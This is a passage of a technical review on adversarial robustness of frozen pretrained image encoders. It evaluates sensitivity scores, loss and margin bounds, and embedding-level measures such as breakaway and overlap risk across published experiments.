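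A test on regression supports this explanation, because it involves no softmax. Nern and colleagues trained heads to predict a single number for each dSprites picture and used the distance from the correct value as the loss. This loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and L(W) is the length of the head's only weight vector. The bound held in all 24 combinations of encoder, norm and task, but it was still at least 7 times too high, and in some cases over 100 times too high. With the adversarially trained encoder under L∞, the measured gap divided by L(W) was 0.10 for a shape's scale and 0.02 for its position. The AS score cannot reflect this fivefold difference because it is the same for all four tasks.

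The margin condition does better, at least on some tasks.

| Encoder and task | Images that meet the condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to scenes | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet to scenes | 56.2% | 85.3% |

Every image that met the condition kept its prediction under attack. Among all the images that kept their predictions, about two thirds met the condition in the best case (scenes with the ImageNet encoder), and about a third did for CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder.

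The condition can also miss nearly all of the robust images. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images only to 128 by 128 pixels for the ImageNet encoder, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, but the share of images that met the condition rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The loss bound was just as uninformative here, because the AS score fell by only a fifth while the measured loss gap fell from 4.14 to 0.90.

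The shares are a little uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Nern and colleagues give 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1% for what appear to be the same three CIFAR-100 experiments. The Fashion-MNIST figure is less than half the one in the table.

Images that meet the condition may be more robust than it guarantees. When Nern and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 16/255, 18.4% of the CIFAR-10 images still withstood the attack, more than the 11.3% that met the condition at 8/255. They take this as a sign that most of the images that met the condition also withstand the doubled attack. This is a reasonable guess, since a large margin helps an image do both, but we can't tell from the totals whether they are the same images.

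The margin can show which images are more fragile even where the condition guarantees very few of them. Ngnawé and colleagues studied classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of 10,000 test images, they compared the top class's lead over the second-highest class with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed to change the prediction. (The lead is proportional to the normalised margin when all the class weight vectors are equally far apart.) The two quantities correlated strongly for most of the classifiers, at up to 0.86, with two exceptions. However, computing the margin requires a trained head, so it can't be done with the encoder alone.

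### The head's weights

The loss bound grows in proportion to L(W), which suggests keeping the head's weights small. Nern and colleagues retrained their heads with a penalty on the squared weights. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 encoder, L(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss gap from 0.74 to 0.46. For Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder, L(W) fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and the gap from 9.4 to 7.3. For scenes on the ImageNet encoder, L(W) fell from 1.4 to 1.2, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

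Nern and colleagues see this as a theoretical and practical argument for regularising the head. They are right about the loss, but it is less clear whether the classifiers resist attacks any better, because lower confidence alone can shrink the loss gap.

Halving both rows of the toy head, for example, lowers the lead from 0.2 to 0.1. The attack now cuts it further to 0.05, so the loss gap drops from 0.046 to 0.024, while the clean loss rises from 0.598 to 0.644. But the classifier makes the same predictions as before on every image, attacked or clean. The normalised margin does not change either, because the lead and the distance between the weight vectors have both halved.

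Training with a penalty rescales the weights and can also turn them towards directions that separate the classes by a wider normalised margin, which would make predictions harder to change. The published comparison reports only the loss, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from a wider margin. Comparing robust accuracy with and without the penalty would show this.

### What is missing before adaptation

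The loss bound contains L(W), which is unknown until the head has been trained. An AS score alone therefore gives no numerical bound on the loss gap unless the score is zero. L(W) ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 across the six heads above, so the same score could imply bounds that differ by a factor of three. Yang and colleagues also point out that a head can compensate for any overall rescaling of the embedding, so a lower score may only mean that the head will need larger weights.

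A user could bound the gap in advance by committing to keep L(W) below a fixed limit during training. With a limit of 1 and the CIFAR-100 encoder's score of 0.98, the gap on the sampled CIFAR-10 images could not exceed 1.96. But a tight limit forces the classifier to be less confident, and the theorem does not show how much the clean loss would rise.

The margin condition has the same gap, since both the lead and the weight difference depend on the head. Yang and colleagues state that pretraining cannot control this part of the guarantee, so they added a pretraining penalty that limits how strongly each layer before the head can amplify a change. On MNIST digits, they then replaced the original head with a new one trained without any penalty. The new classifier withstood larger perturbations than one built on an ordinary encoder, with no loss of clean accuracy. This is evidence that a more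 stable encoder can help a head not trained for robustness, though the network had only one hidden layer.

Proving such a guarantee in advance requires assumptions about the head that training will produce. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) bases these on the assumption that each input is a combination of a few hidden features. In this setting, a head trained only on clean data inherits the encoder's robustness if each hidden unit responds to a single feature. An encoder that minimises the ordinary pretraining loss can pass on no such robustness. Nern and colleagues' theorems require no assumption about the data, but they don't establish which head training will find.

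Both theorems need the largest movement of the embedding, or an upper bound on it. PGD can underestimate this movement, so an image can appear to meet the margin condition when it does not. For example, if the toy head has the weight difference (3, 1), an image with a lead of 0.8 has a normalised margin of 0.253. If PGD gets stuck at a movement of 0.141, as it did from one of the earlier starting points, the image appears to meet the condition. Its prediction is still not safe, because the corner that PGD missed changes the lead by 1.0.

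For the same reason, the perfect record in the published test is weaker evidence than it seems. Nern and colleagues used PGD both to measure the movement of the embedding and to attack the classifier. If poor gradients made PGD miss the worst perturbations, the embedding would look more stable and the predictions more robust than they are. The test shows that the measurements agree with the theorem, which is unsurprising given the proof, but it cannot confirm that any particular image is safe.

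A real certificate uses a proven upper limit instead of the attack. In the form that *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls standard, dividing the score lead by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a safe perturbation size, up to a factor that depends on the norm. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a training method that adjusts the class scores so that the classifier needs a wide enough lead. Such a limit may not be practical for a large pretrained encoder.

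Both theorems assume a linear head, and Nern and colleagues say that their results do not cover a head with hidden layers. The loss bound would still hold with the head's Lipschitz constant in place of L(W), since the proof uses only a limit on how far the scores can move when the embedding moves. But a useful value for that constant is hard to find. A common estimate multiplies the norms of the layers, and it can be far too high. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* gives a network in which this product grows without limit, even though a better estimate, computed from the paths through the network, is zero.

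## Does the score forecast robustness when only the head is trained?

Both theorems need a trained head before they give a number. Nern and colleagues also tested the AS score as a simple forecast of robustness. They measured it on a task's unlabelled images, trained a head on the frozen encoder, attacked the resulting classifier, and checked whether high scores coincided with large drops in performance.

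### The test and the rule

Nern and colleagues used the two adversarially trained encoders, the three downstream tasks and the budgets from the earlier comparisons. They trained the linear heads on clean images and, for reference, measured each encoder on its own pretraining dataset.

| Encoder | Images | AS score | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Relative loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
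|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 0.21 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.55 | 0.9 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 1.05 | 0.61 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 84% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 0.19 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Scenes | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
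| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.22 | 4.36 | 18.8 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0.36 | 9.76 | 26.1 | 87% | 0% |

The relative loss gap is the robust loss gap divided by the clean loss, so a value of 1 means the attack doubles the loss.

Nern and colleagues derive a rule from these rows that compares two scores for the same encoder, one on the pretraining images and one on the downstream task's images. We can expect robustness to carry over to the new task if both scores are similarly small, and to be lost if the downstream score is much higher. The rule applies only to linear probing, since they found no such relationship for full fine-tuning.

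Four of the six downstream cases fit the rule well. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the scores on CIFAR-10 and on the scenes are within 5% of the score on the pretraining images, and both classifiers keep more than half of their accuracy under attack. With the ImageNet encoder, the score on CIFAR-10 is 12 times the score on the pretraining images, the score on Fashion-MNIST is 42 times as high, and accuracy under attack collapses on both.

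In the other two cases, Fashion-MNIST on the CIFAR-100 encoder and the scenes on the ImageNet encoder, the score is about 2.1 times the pretraining score. Yet the Fashion-MNIST classifier loses 28 percentage points of accuracy under attack and the scene classifier loses 6. Nern and colleagues don't discuss either case when they present the rule, and they set no threshold for "much higher", so a user who finds a doubled score can't tell how much robustness to expect.

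The rule requires the scores to be small as well as similar. The ordinarily trained dSprites encoder has a score of 23.80 for every task, including the one it was pretrained on, but it had no robustness to transfer. The rule therefore works best for an encoder already known to be robust on its pretraining data. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training stabilizes the embeddings of images like those it used, and that a much higher score means the new images are too different to benefit.

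The rule also requires a sample of the pretraining images, or of similar images, so someone who downloads an encoder without knowing what it was trained on cannot compute the reference score.

### Two rows carry the correlation

Nern and colleagues describe the score and the loss gap as correlated, but they give no coefficient. A separate calculation from the eight rows above gives a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.57 between the AS score and the relative loss gap. This is weak evidence, since two random orderings of eight items would reach that value more than one time in twenty.

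Nearly all of the rank correlation comes from the two collapses, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder. Without them, the correlation over the other six rows is −0.03. The rule also came from these rows, so they can illustrate it but not test it.

The eight rows aren't really comparable with each other either, because they mix two encoders, two image sizes and two budgets. The most robust of the six downstream classifiers has a score of 2.75 and a robust accuracy of 85.3% under an L∞ budget of 1/255. The lowest of all eight scores, 0.98, belongs to a classifier with a robust accuracy of 42.2% under a much larger budget, 8/255. Their encoders may also output numbers on quite different scales.

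Comparing tasks that share an encoder is fairer. Each of the two encoders gives three such pairs, and in four of the six pairs the task with the lower score has the higher robust accuracy. Clean accuracy also predicts the order correctly in four of the six, so the score seems to have no advantage over it.

The mistakes differ greatly in size, though. Both of the score's mistakes come from ranking CIFAR-10 as the safest task on the CIFAR-100 encoder, when its robust accuracy is about 14 points below that of the other two tasks. One of clean accuracy's mistakes is trivial (0.6 points), but the other ranks CIFAR-10 above the scenes on the ImageNet encoder, where its robust accuracy is 69 points lower. The score orders that pair correctly and needs no labels.

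Clean accuracy may be more useful when the head gets adversarial training. Hua and colleagues compared adversarial linear probing with adversarial full fine-tuning and measured how much more robust the first was on each task. This advantage had a correlation of 0.896 with a measure of how well ordinary linear probing transferred to the task. Their explanation is that if the encoder's existing features suit the new task, a head can use them unchanged and keep their robustness. An AS score contains no information about whether the features suit the task. But Hua and colleagues' predictor requires labels and a trained head, so it is available later and takes more work to obtain.

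### When loss and accuracy disagree

Whether a forecast succeeded can depend on whether we check it against the loss or against robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier for two classes gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.99, and an attack lowers this to 0.60. The loss rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51, but the prediction is still right. On a second image, the attack lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49. The loss rises by only 6%, from 0.67 to 0.71, but the prediction is now wrong. The average rise in loss therefore comes mostly from the first image, even though only the second lowers robust accuracy.

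On the CIFAR-100 encoder, Fashion-MNIST has about twice the AS score of CIFAR-10 and twice the relative loss gap, which is consistent with the forecast. But its absolute gap is only slightly larger, and it loses slightly less accuracy under attack. Most of the difference in the relative gap comes from dividing by the clean loss, which makes a classifier look less robust if it does well on clean images. The clean loss is 0.45 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.82 on CIFAR-10.

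A similar case occurs with the ImageNet encoder. Its score is 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on the scenes. The relative loss gap rises with the score, from 0.19 to 0.57, but the absolute gap falls from 0.26 to 0.14.

The score looks more predictive when robustness is measured by the relative gap. With the absolute gap, the rank correlation over the eight rows drops from 0.57 to about 0.40. The absolute gap is also the quantity the theorem bounds. The relative gap divides it by the clean loss, which depends on how well the head performs without an attack, and that cannot be determined from an AS score.

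The head can change the relative gap considerably even when the encoder and dataset stay the same. In the table above, the clean loss on CIFAR-100 is 2.71 and the relative gap is 0.21. In another experiment with what appears to be the same encoder and dataset, Nern and colleagues report a clean loss of 1.28 and a loss under attack of 2.1, for a relative gap of 0.64. The likely reason is that the first figures come from the encoder's original head, which was trained adversarially, and the second from a new head trained on clean images. If so, the relative gaps in the two pretraining rows are low partly because their heads were trained differently, and some of the apparent loss of robustness in the downstream rows comes from the new heads.

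### Changing only the images

The score forecasts robustness much better when the task, the encoder and the budget stay fixed. Nern and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-100 with random noise or zoom blur, which overlays copies of a picture enlarged by different amounts. They trained a new head on each version, using the encoder pretrained on ordinary CIFAR-100.

| Version of CIFAR-100 | AS score | Robust loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
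|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.835 | 0.82 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
| Noise, weakest | 0.892 | 0.89 | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Noise, medium | 0.915 | 0.93 | 65.3% | 43.3% |
| Noise, strongest | 0.949 | 1.0 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Blur, weakest | 1.001 | 1.03 | 65.4% | 41.2% |
| Blur, medium | 1.031 | 1.06 | 65.7% | 40.3% |
| Blur, strongest | 1.195 | 1.3 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

The score ranks all seven loss gaps correctly. For robust accuracy, it swaps two neighbouring versions that are only 0.3 points apart.

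The score also reflects a difference in robustness that clean accuracy does not. Clean accuracy is almost the same under the strongest noise (63.6%) and the strongest blur (63.9%). The scores are 0.949 for noise and 1.195 for blur, and the blurred version is 5.4 points less robust, as its higher score predicts. This is the paper's best evidence that the score is informative about more than large failures.

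But this evidence covers only an easy case. The seven versions contain the same photographs and the same 100 classes, so the heads are trained on nearly the same task, and the length of the longest row of weights ranges only from 3.31 to 3.47. Moving to a new task changes the photographs, the classes and the weights all at once. Robust accuracy also fell at different rates as the score rose, by about 5 points per 0.1 with noise and about 3 points per 0.1 with blur.

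Such small differences are meaningful only within one set of measurements. Comparing the medium blur's score, 1.031, with the paper's other score for the original images, 1.0, would suggest that almost nothing had changed, even though robust accuracy had dropped by 6.5 points.

The results are less clear when Nern and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images to three sizes for the ImageNet encoder and train a head for each size.

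| Size in pixels | AS score | Relative loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 by 256 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 92% | 16% |
| 128 by 128 | 12.7 | 2.2 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 by 64 | 8.2 | 0.43 | 64% | 48% |

As the images get smaller, the score and the loss gap fall together, as predicted. Robust accuracy rises and then falls, because at the smallest size the encoder no longer separates the classes well enough. The classifier for 64-pixel images loses the fewest points under attack, 16 compared with 29 for 128-pixel images, but its accuracy is much lower to begin with. Choosing the size with the lowest score would give a classifier that is less accurate than the middle one both with and without an attack.

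The middle row also fits the rule poorly. Its score is still ten times the encoder's score on ImageNet, so by the rule robustness should not transfer, yet the attack fails on two thirds of the correctly classified pictures. The smaller picture size may be part of the explanation. An L∞ budget of 1/255 applies to each value separately, so halving a picture's width and height halves the greatest L2 length of the perturbation. The ImageNet score is also for full-size images. A fair comparison would measure ImageNet pictures at 128 by 128 pixels too, but the published results don't include this.

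### Changing only the encoder

The regression experiments on dSprites are closer to the choice a user faces, because they compare three encoders with the same architecture on the same images with the same budget. For each of the four tasks, Nern and colleagues report the loss gap divided by the length of the head's weight vector. These are the results for an L∞ budget of 16/255.

| Encoder | AS score | Scale | Orientation | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
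|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinarily trained | 23.80 | 3.32 | 1.20 | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| Untrained | 29.25 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 1.84 |

The adversarially trained encoder's score is about a tenth of the others', and its gaps are at least 13 times smaller on every task. The score doesn't predict which of the other two encoders is more robust. The untrained one's score is 23% higher, but it does worse on only two of the four tasks. Under an L2 budget, however, the score predicts the order correctly on all four tasks. The ordinarily trained encoder's score is nearly twice the untrained one's (3.15 and 1.69), and it does worse on every task.

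These results suggest that a tenfold difference in score is reliable but a 20% difference is not. However, they come from one small network, and dividing the loss gap by the length of the weights removes some of the head's influence. A user would experience the undivided gap, and the order could be different.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

The robust accuracies in these tests may be too high. For the CIFAR-100 network with a new head, Nern and colleagues measured 67.3% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists what seems to be the same network with its original head. Its clean accuracy there is 68.75%, but its robust accuracy is 31.85% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is generally stronger than plain PGD.

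The two results are not directly comparable because the heads differ. But a head trained only on clean images is unlikely to make the network 15 points more robust than the head from its adversarial training. The weaker attack is a more likely cause of the gap.

The two collapses would still appear under a stronger attack, which could not raise the robust accuracies of 16% and 0%. The smaller differences might change. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are 14 points apart on the CIFAR-100 encoder, about the same as the discrepancy with the leaderboard, and an attack that found more of the harmful perturbations could reduce accuracy on one task more than the other. The scene and Fashion-MNIST classifiers on that encoder are only 0.6 points apart, too close to rank even with these figures.

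The test therefore supports using the score to warn of large failures, but not to choose between tasks whose scores differ by a factor of two. A downstream score more than ten times the pretraining score is a good reason to expect poor robustness, or at least to attack a trained classifier before relying on it.

### Evidence since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of this test with more encoders or tasks. Çağatan and colleagues found that encoders vulnerable on ImageNet tend to stay vulnerable after linear probing, but they measured vulnerability by lost accuracy, which needs labels. Other studies have tested parts of the idea with different measures.

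Pulfer and colleagues provide good evidence that large movements of the embedding severely harm task performance. They froze a small DINOv2 encoder, trained heads for classification and segmentation, and attacked the encoder's output without using either head. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 1% of the pixel range. The encoder outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. Moving the whole-image vector cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 7.9%, and moving the patch vectors cut it to 0.1%. An attack on the classifier itself cut it to 0.0%, so knowing the head helped the attacker very little.

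The attacks on the embedding also damaged both tasks, whereas an attack aimed at the segmentation head left classification accuracy at 40.6%, far higher than either embedding attack did. That is encouraging for a measure meant to cover many heads at once. It may also ease the worry that an embedding moves furthest in directions that a head mostly ignores, because for this encoder the movement affected both heads enough to ruin their predictions. But a DINOv2 encoder about four times as large also collapsed in the same comparison, so the experiment includes no robust encoder and can't test whether a score would distinguish robust encoders from fragile ones.

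The later evidence on finer differences concerns ordinary image damage rather than attacks. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how widely an image's embeddings spread under changes such as blur and frost. With linear heads on a large frozen DINOv2 encoder, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the spread grew, and the spread predicted accuracy with low error. This resembles the noise and blur results on CIFAR-100, where the encoder and task stayed fixed while the images changed. Neither result shows whether such a linear relationship would hold for a different task.

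Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) found a less orderly relationship in chest X-rays. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, they tested four frozen encoders, with a small network between each encoder and the linear classifier. They compared the cosine similarity of clean and altered embeddings with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to an image with a disease than to one without it. Under added noise, both measures fell most for the same encoder, with similarity falling to 0.33 and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.54. The other three encoders barely changed on either measure.

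The agreement did not hold under changes of brightness and contrast. For two encoders, similarity was lowest, at about 0.4, at the setting that Mansur and colleagues call the mildest, although AUROC kept falling up to the strongest. The label is misleading, because the "mildest" brightness setting multiplies every pixel value by 0.3, which makes the picture so dark that a large shift in the embedding is to be expected. But the classifiers did worse on the brightest pictures, whose embeddings had moved less, so the size of the shift was a poor guide to the loss in performance. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the classifiers reached only 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images, so there was little room for a decline that any measure could track.

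## How can the sensitivity of different encoders be compared?

Most of the comparisons so far kept the encoder fixed and changed the task or the images. Someone choosing an encoder needs to compare different encoders on the same task. AS scores are unsuitable for this because they depend on the scale of each encoder's output.

### The problem of scale

If an encoder has a linear head, multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the class scores unchanged, so the classifier makes the same predictions and withstands the same attacks. But an attack now moves each embedding ten times as far, so the AS score is ten times as large. For the two-pixel encoder, it would rise from 0.316 to 3.16 without any change in robustness.

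Both theorems account for this. The loss bound multiplies the AS score by L(W), which is now a tenth of its old value. In the margin condition, the movement of the embedding and the normalised margin both grow tenfold. But these corrections come from the head, which doesn't exist before adaptation.

The head can offset much of the difference between encoders' scores. In Nern and colleagues' results on scene images, the ImageNet encoder's score is 2.6 times the CIFAR-100 encoder's (2.75 versus 1.05), but its head has smaller weights, so the products of score and L(W) are much closer, at about 3.9 and 3.3.

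A simple remedy is to divide the movement by the length of the clean embedding. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) uses the median of this ratio to measure how much a non-adversarial change in preprocessing alters an encoder's output. The division cancels the scale, but the ratio still depends on where the embeddings lie relative to the origin. An embedding of length 2 that moves by 0.5 has a ratio of 0.25. If we add a constant vector to every embedding so that this one has length 102, the ratio drops to about 0.005. The head's biases can offset the constant, so the classifier again stays the same.

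Cosine similarity also ignores scale and has the same weakness, so Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average embedding first. Without this step, the similarity can be misleading. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked images to make their embeddings imitate those of other images. For the encoder MAE, the median cosine similarity to the imitated image was 0.99 after five steps, even though the attack had closed only about a fifth of the L2 distance. This is probably because MAE's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction to begin with.

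The distances between clean images are a better yardstick, because they grow with the scale of the embedding and don't depend on the origin. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) divided the distance from an attacked image's embedding to real images of its original class by an average distance between real images. An attacked image that stayed among the real ones would have a ratio of about 1, but many had a higher ratio. This calculation needs class labels, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska proposed measures that use the same yardstick without them.

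### Comparing a movement with the distances between images

To illustrate all of these measures, suppose an encoder outputs a single number, and an attacker can move the embeddings of four images within the following ranges.

| Image | Clean embedding | Range within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 to 2.4 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| C | 5 | 4.5 to 5.3 |
| D | 10 | 9 to 10.5 |

Three of the measures use the untargeted attack described earlier, which moves an embedding as far as possible from its clean position. Here it moves A to 2.4, B to 1.5, C to 4.5 and D to 9. In the formulas below, x̂ is the image x after this attack, and x′ and x″ are other images chosen at random.

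The universal quantile is the measure behind the earlier comparison of 5, 10 and 50 attack steps, the share of pairs of clean images whose embeddings are no further apart than the attack moved x:

universal quantile of x = P( ‖g(x′) − g(x″)‖ ≤ ‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖ )

The six distances between the clean embeddings are 2, 3, 5, 5, 8 and 10. The attack moves A by 2.4, and only one of the six distances is 2.4 or less, so A's universal quantile is 1/6, or 17%. If the encoder's output were ten times as large, the movement and the distances would all grow tenfold and the quantile would still be 17%.

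A low quantile can be misleading where the embeddings are crowded. Although A has moved only a short way by the standards of the whole collection, it is now 0.4 from B and 2.4 from its own clean position. The breakaway risk counts such cases:

breakaway risk = P( ‖g(x̂) − g(x′)‖ < ‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖ )

The risk is the chance that an attacked image's embedding lies closer to the embedding of a randomly chosen other image than to its own clean embedding. Of the 12 possible pairs of an attacked image and another image, only A with B meets this condition, so the risk is 1/12, or 8.3%.

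Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images that remain closer to their own clean embedding than to any other. This is true of B, C and D but not A, so the accuracy is 75%.

Adding more images of the same kind to the collection leaves the breakaway risk about the same, because it is a proportion, but tends to lower nearest-neighbour accuracy, because a single closer image is enough to cause an error. Reports of nearest-neighbour accuracy should therefore include the number of images available as neighbours.

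A larger budget can even lower the breakaway risk. Suppose the attacker can now move A anywhere from −3 to 2.4. The untargeted attack moves A to −3, the point furthest from its clean position, and away from all the other images. A is then 3 from its clean position and 5 from B, so the breakaway risk drops to zero. The encoder is no safer, because the attacker can still move A exactly onto B, but the untargeted attack doesn't search for that perturbation.

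### Imitating another image

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that a barely visible perturbation can make a network's internal representation of an image closely resemble that of a different natural image.

The attack is a practical threat when many classifiers share a public encoder. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who knows the encoder but not the weights or training data of the classifier built on it. The attacker perturbs a picture of a cat until its embedding resembles that of a dog, a threat Petrov and Kwiatkowska call impersonation. If the two embeddings match exactly, any head gives both pictures the same label, so the attacker doesn't need to query the classifier while preparing the picture. In practice the match is approximate, because the perturbation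 has to stay small. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on classifiers for faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers.

The targeted attack also uses PGD, but each step changes the image to reduce the distance between its embedding and the target's, instead of increasing the distance from the clean embedding. Below, x→t is the image x after an attack that moves its embedding toward that of the image t.

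The relative quantile is the share of the original distance that remains after the attack:

relative quantile = ‖g(x→t) − g(t)‖ / ‖g(x) − g(t)‖

If A imitates C, it can reach 2.4, which leaves 2.6 of the original 5, or 52%. If A imitates B, nothing remains and the relative quantile is zero. A higher relative quantile means a more robust encoder, unlike the universal quantile, where lower is better.

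A remaining distance of 50% is a useful reference point because, by the triangle inequality, an attacked embedding below this threshold must be closer to the target than to its clean position.

The last two measures attack both images of a pair, each to imitate the other. The overlap risk is the chance that x's clean embedding ends up closer to the attacked t than to the attacked x:

overlap risk = P( ‖g(x) − g(t→x)‖ < ‖g(x) − g(x→t)‖ )

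The attack moves A to 2 and B to 1.5. A's clean embedding is closer to the attacked B (distance 1.5) than to the attacked A (distance 2), so A and B overlap. None of the other five pairs overlap, so the overlap risk is 1/6, or 17%.

The adversarial margin is the difference between these two distances, divided by the distance between the clean embeddings:

adversarial margin = ( ‖g(x) − g(t→x)‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x→t)‖ ) / ‖g(x) − g(t)‖

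The margin is (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25 for A and B, and (4.5 − 2.4)/5 = 0.42 for A and C. A negative margin means overlap, so the overlap risk is the share of pairs with a negative margin.

If the two ranges overlap, an attacker can give two images from different classes the same embedding, and no classifier on that encoder can be right about both under attack. With one-dimensional embeddings, as here, a negative margin proves that the ranges overlap. With 2,048 dimensions, it only suggests an overlap, because the attack may move the two embeddings in different directions so that they never meet.

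None of these measures takes class into account, although confusing two images of the same class may do no harm. Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that this matters little because a perturbed image looks the same as the original, so its embedding should stay closer to the original's than to any other image's, however similar. This is a reasonable standard for an encoder but stricter than most tasks require. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs still gives the right answer if an attack makes the encoder confuse one cat with another.

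### Seven encoders on the same images

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared seven encoders based on ResNet-50, a common image network. One was trained on labelled images and six on unlabelled ones. They attacked 1,000 images from PASS, a collection of unlabelled photographs without people, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). They used 10,000 PASS images to estimate the usual distances between clean embeddings. The table omits the universal quantile and gives the median relative quantile after 50 steps.

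| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Overlap risk | Median adversarial margin | Relative quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained with labels | 0.120% | 0.0% | 92.5% | −18.6% | 27.4% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 4.1% | 37.6% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 0.1% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 44.3% |
| SimCLR | 0.039% | 0.1% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 36.4% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
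| MOCO with altered negatives | 0.211% | 0.0% | 93.5% | −27.2% | 22.2% |
| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 0.0% | 91.8% | −16.5% | 20.5% |

No encoder is best on every measure. SimCLR has the lowest breakaway risk, and PixPro has the largest median margin. AMDIM has the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times SimCLR's, but it also has the lowest overlap risk and the highest relative quantile. Its embeddings can therefore move past those of other images, yet they are comparatively hard to steer towards a chosen target. A user would have to decide which of these failures matters more for the task.

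The breakaway risks are small but consistent with nearest-neighbour accuracies of almost zero, because a single closer image is enough to make the match fail. With MOCOv2's risk of 0.254%, about 25 of 10,000 other images lie closer, on average, to the attacked embedding than its own clean embedding does. SimCLR's much lower risk still leaves about four such images, and AMDIM's leaves about 41. Their nearest-neighbour accuracies are the same, at one attacked image in a thousand.

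These small risks are harder to reconcile with the universal quantiles. After ten steps, the attack had already moved MOCOv2's embeddings further than 99% of the distances between clean images, and the breakaway measurement used 25 steps. Yet only a quarter of a percent of other images were closer to the attacked embedding than the original was.

An attacked embedding is closer to another image than to its own original only if the attack has moved it towards that image by more than half the distance between the two clean embeddings. Movement at right angles to that direction doesn't affect which is closer. For example, if a neighbour is 1 away and the attack moves the embedding by 100 at right angles to it, the attacked embedding is 100 from its own clean position and 100.005 from the neighbour, so the original is still slightly closer. The attacks on these encoders probably push the embeddings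 largely away from the region that clean images occupy. Breakaway risk doesn't measure such movement, which may still change a head's output.

The universal quantile reflects the full movement but soon stops distinguishing between encoders. PixPro led after five steps (14.35%), but after 50 all seven encoders were at 99.90%, apparently the highest value on the scale.

The encoders stay distinguishable for more steps under targeted attacks, although their order still changes. MOCOv2 looks more robust than the MOCO variant after five steps (relative quantiles of 65.6% and 61.5%) but less robust after 50 (20.5% and 22.2%). SimSiam is almost level with SimCLR after five steps, at 73% and 75%, but well behind after 50, at 28% and 36%. AMDIM has the highest relative quantile at every number of steps reported, but all seven encoders, including AMDIM, are past the halfway point after 50 steps.

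The overlap risks in the table come from attacks of only ten steps of 0.001, which can cover only a fifth of the budget. An overlap risk of 34% therefore reflects a fairly weak attack, and a longer one might well change both the figures and the order of the encoders.

### Differences other than scale

These measures cancel a uniform change of scale, but the head can also undo changes that affect only some of the embedding's numbers. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the head uses only the second. Two typical clean images differ by 10 in the first number and 1 in the second, and an attack can change each number by 1. The attack moves the embedding by 1.41, or 14% of the distance between the images, but it changes the number the head uses by as much as the two images differ.

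If we multiply the second number by 100 and divide its weight in the head by 100, the classifier is unchanged. But the images are now 100.5 apart, and the attack moves the embedding by 100, over 99% of that distance. Measured by the universal quantile, the encoder has gone from fairly stable to very unstable. Two real encoders can also differ in this way, because their training doesn't fix how much of the output's variation goes to features that a later task will use.

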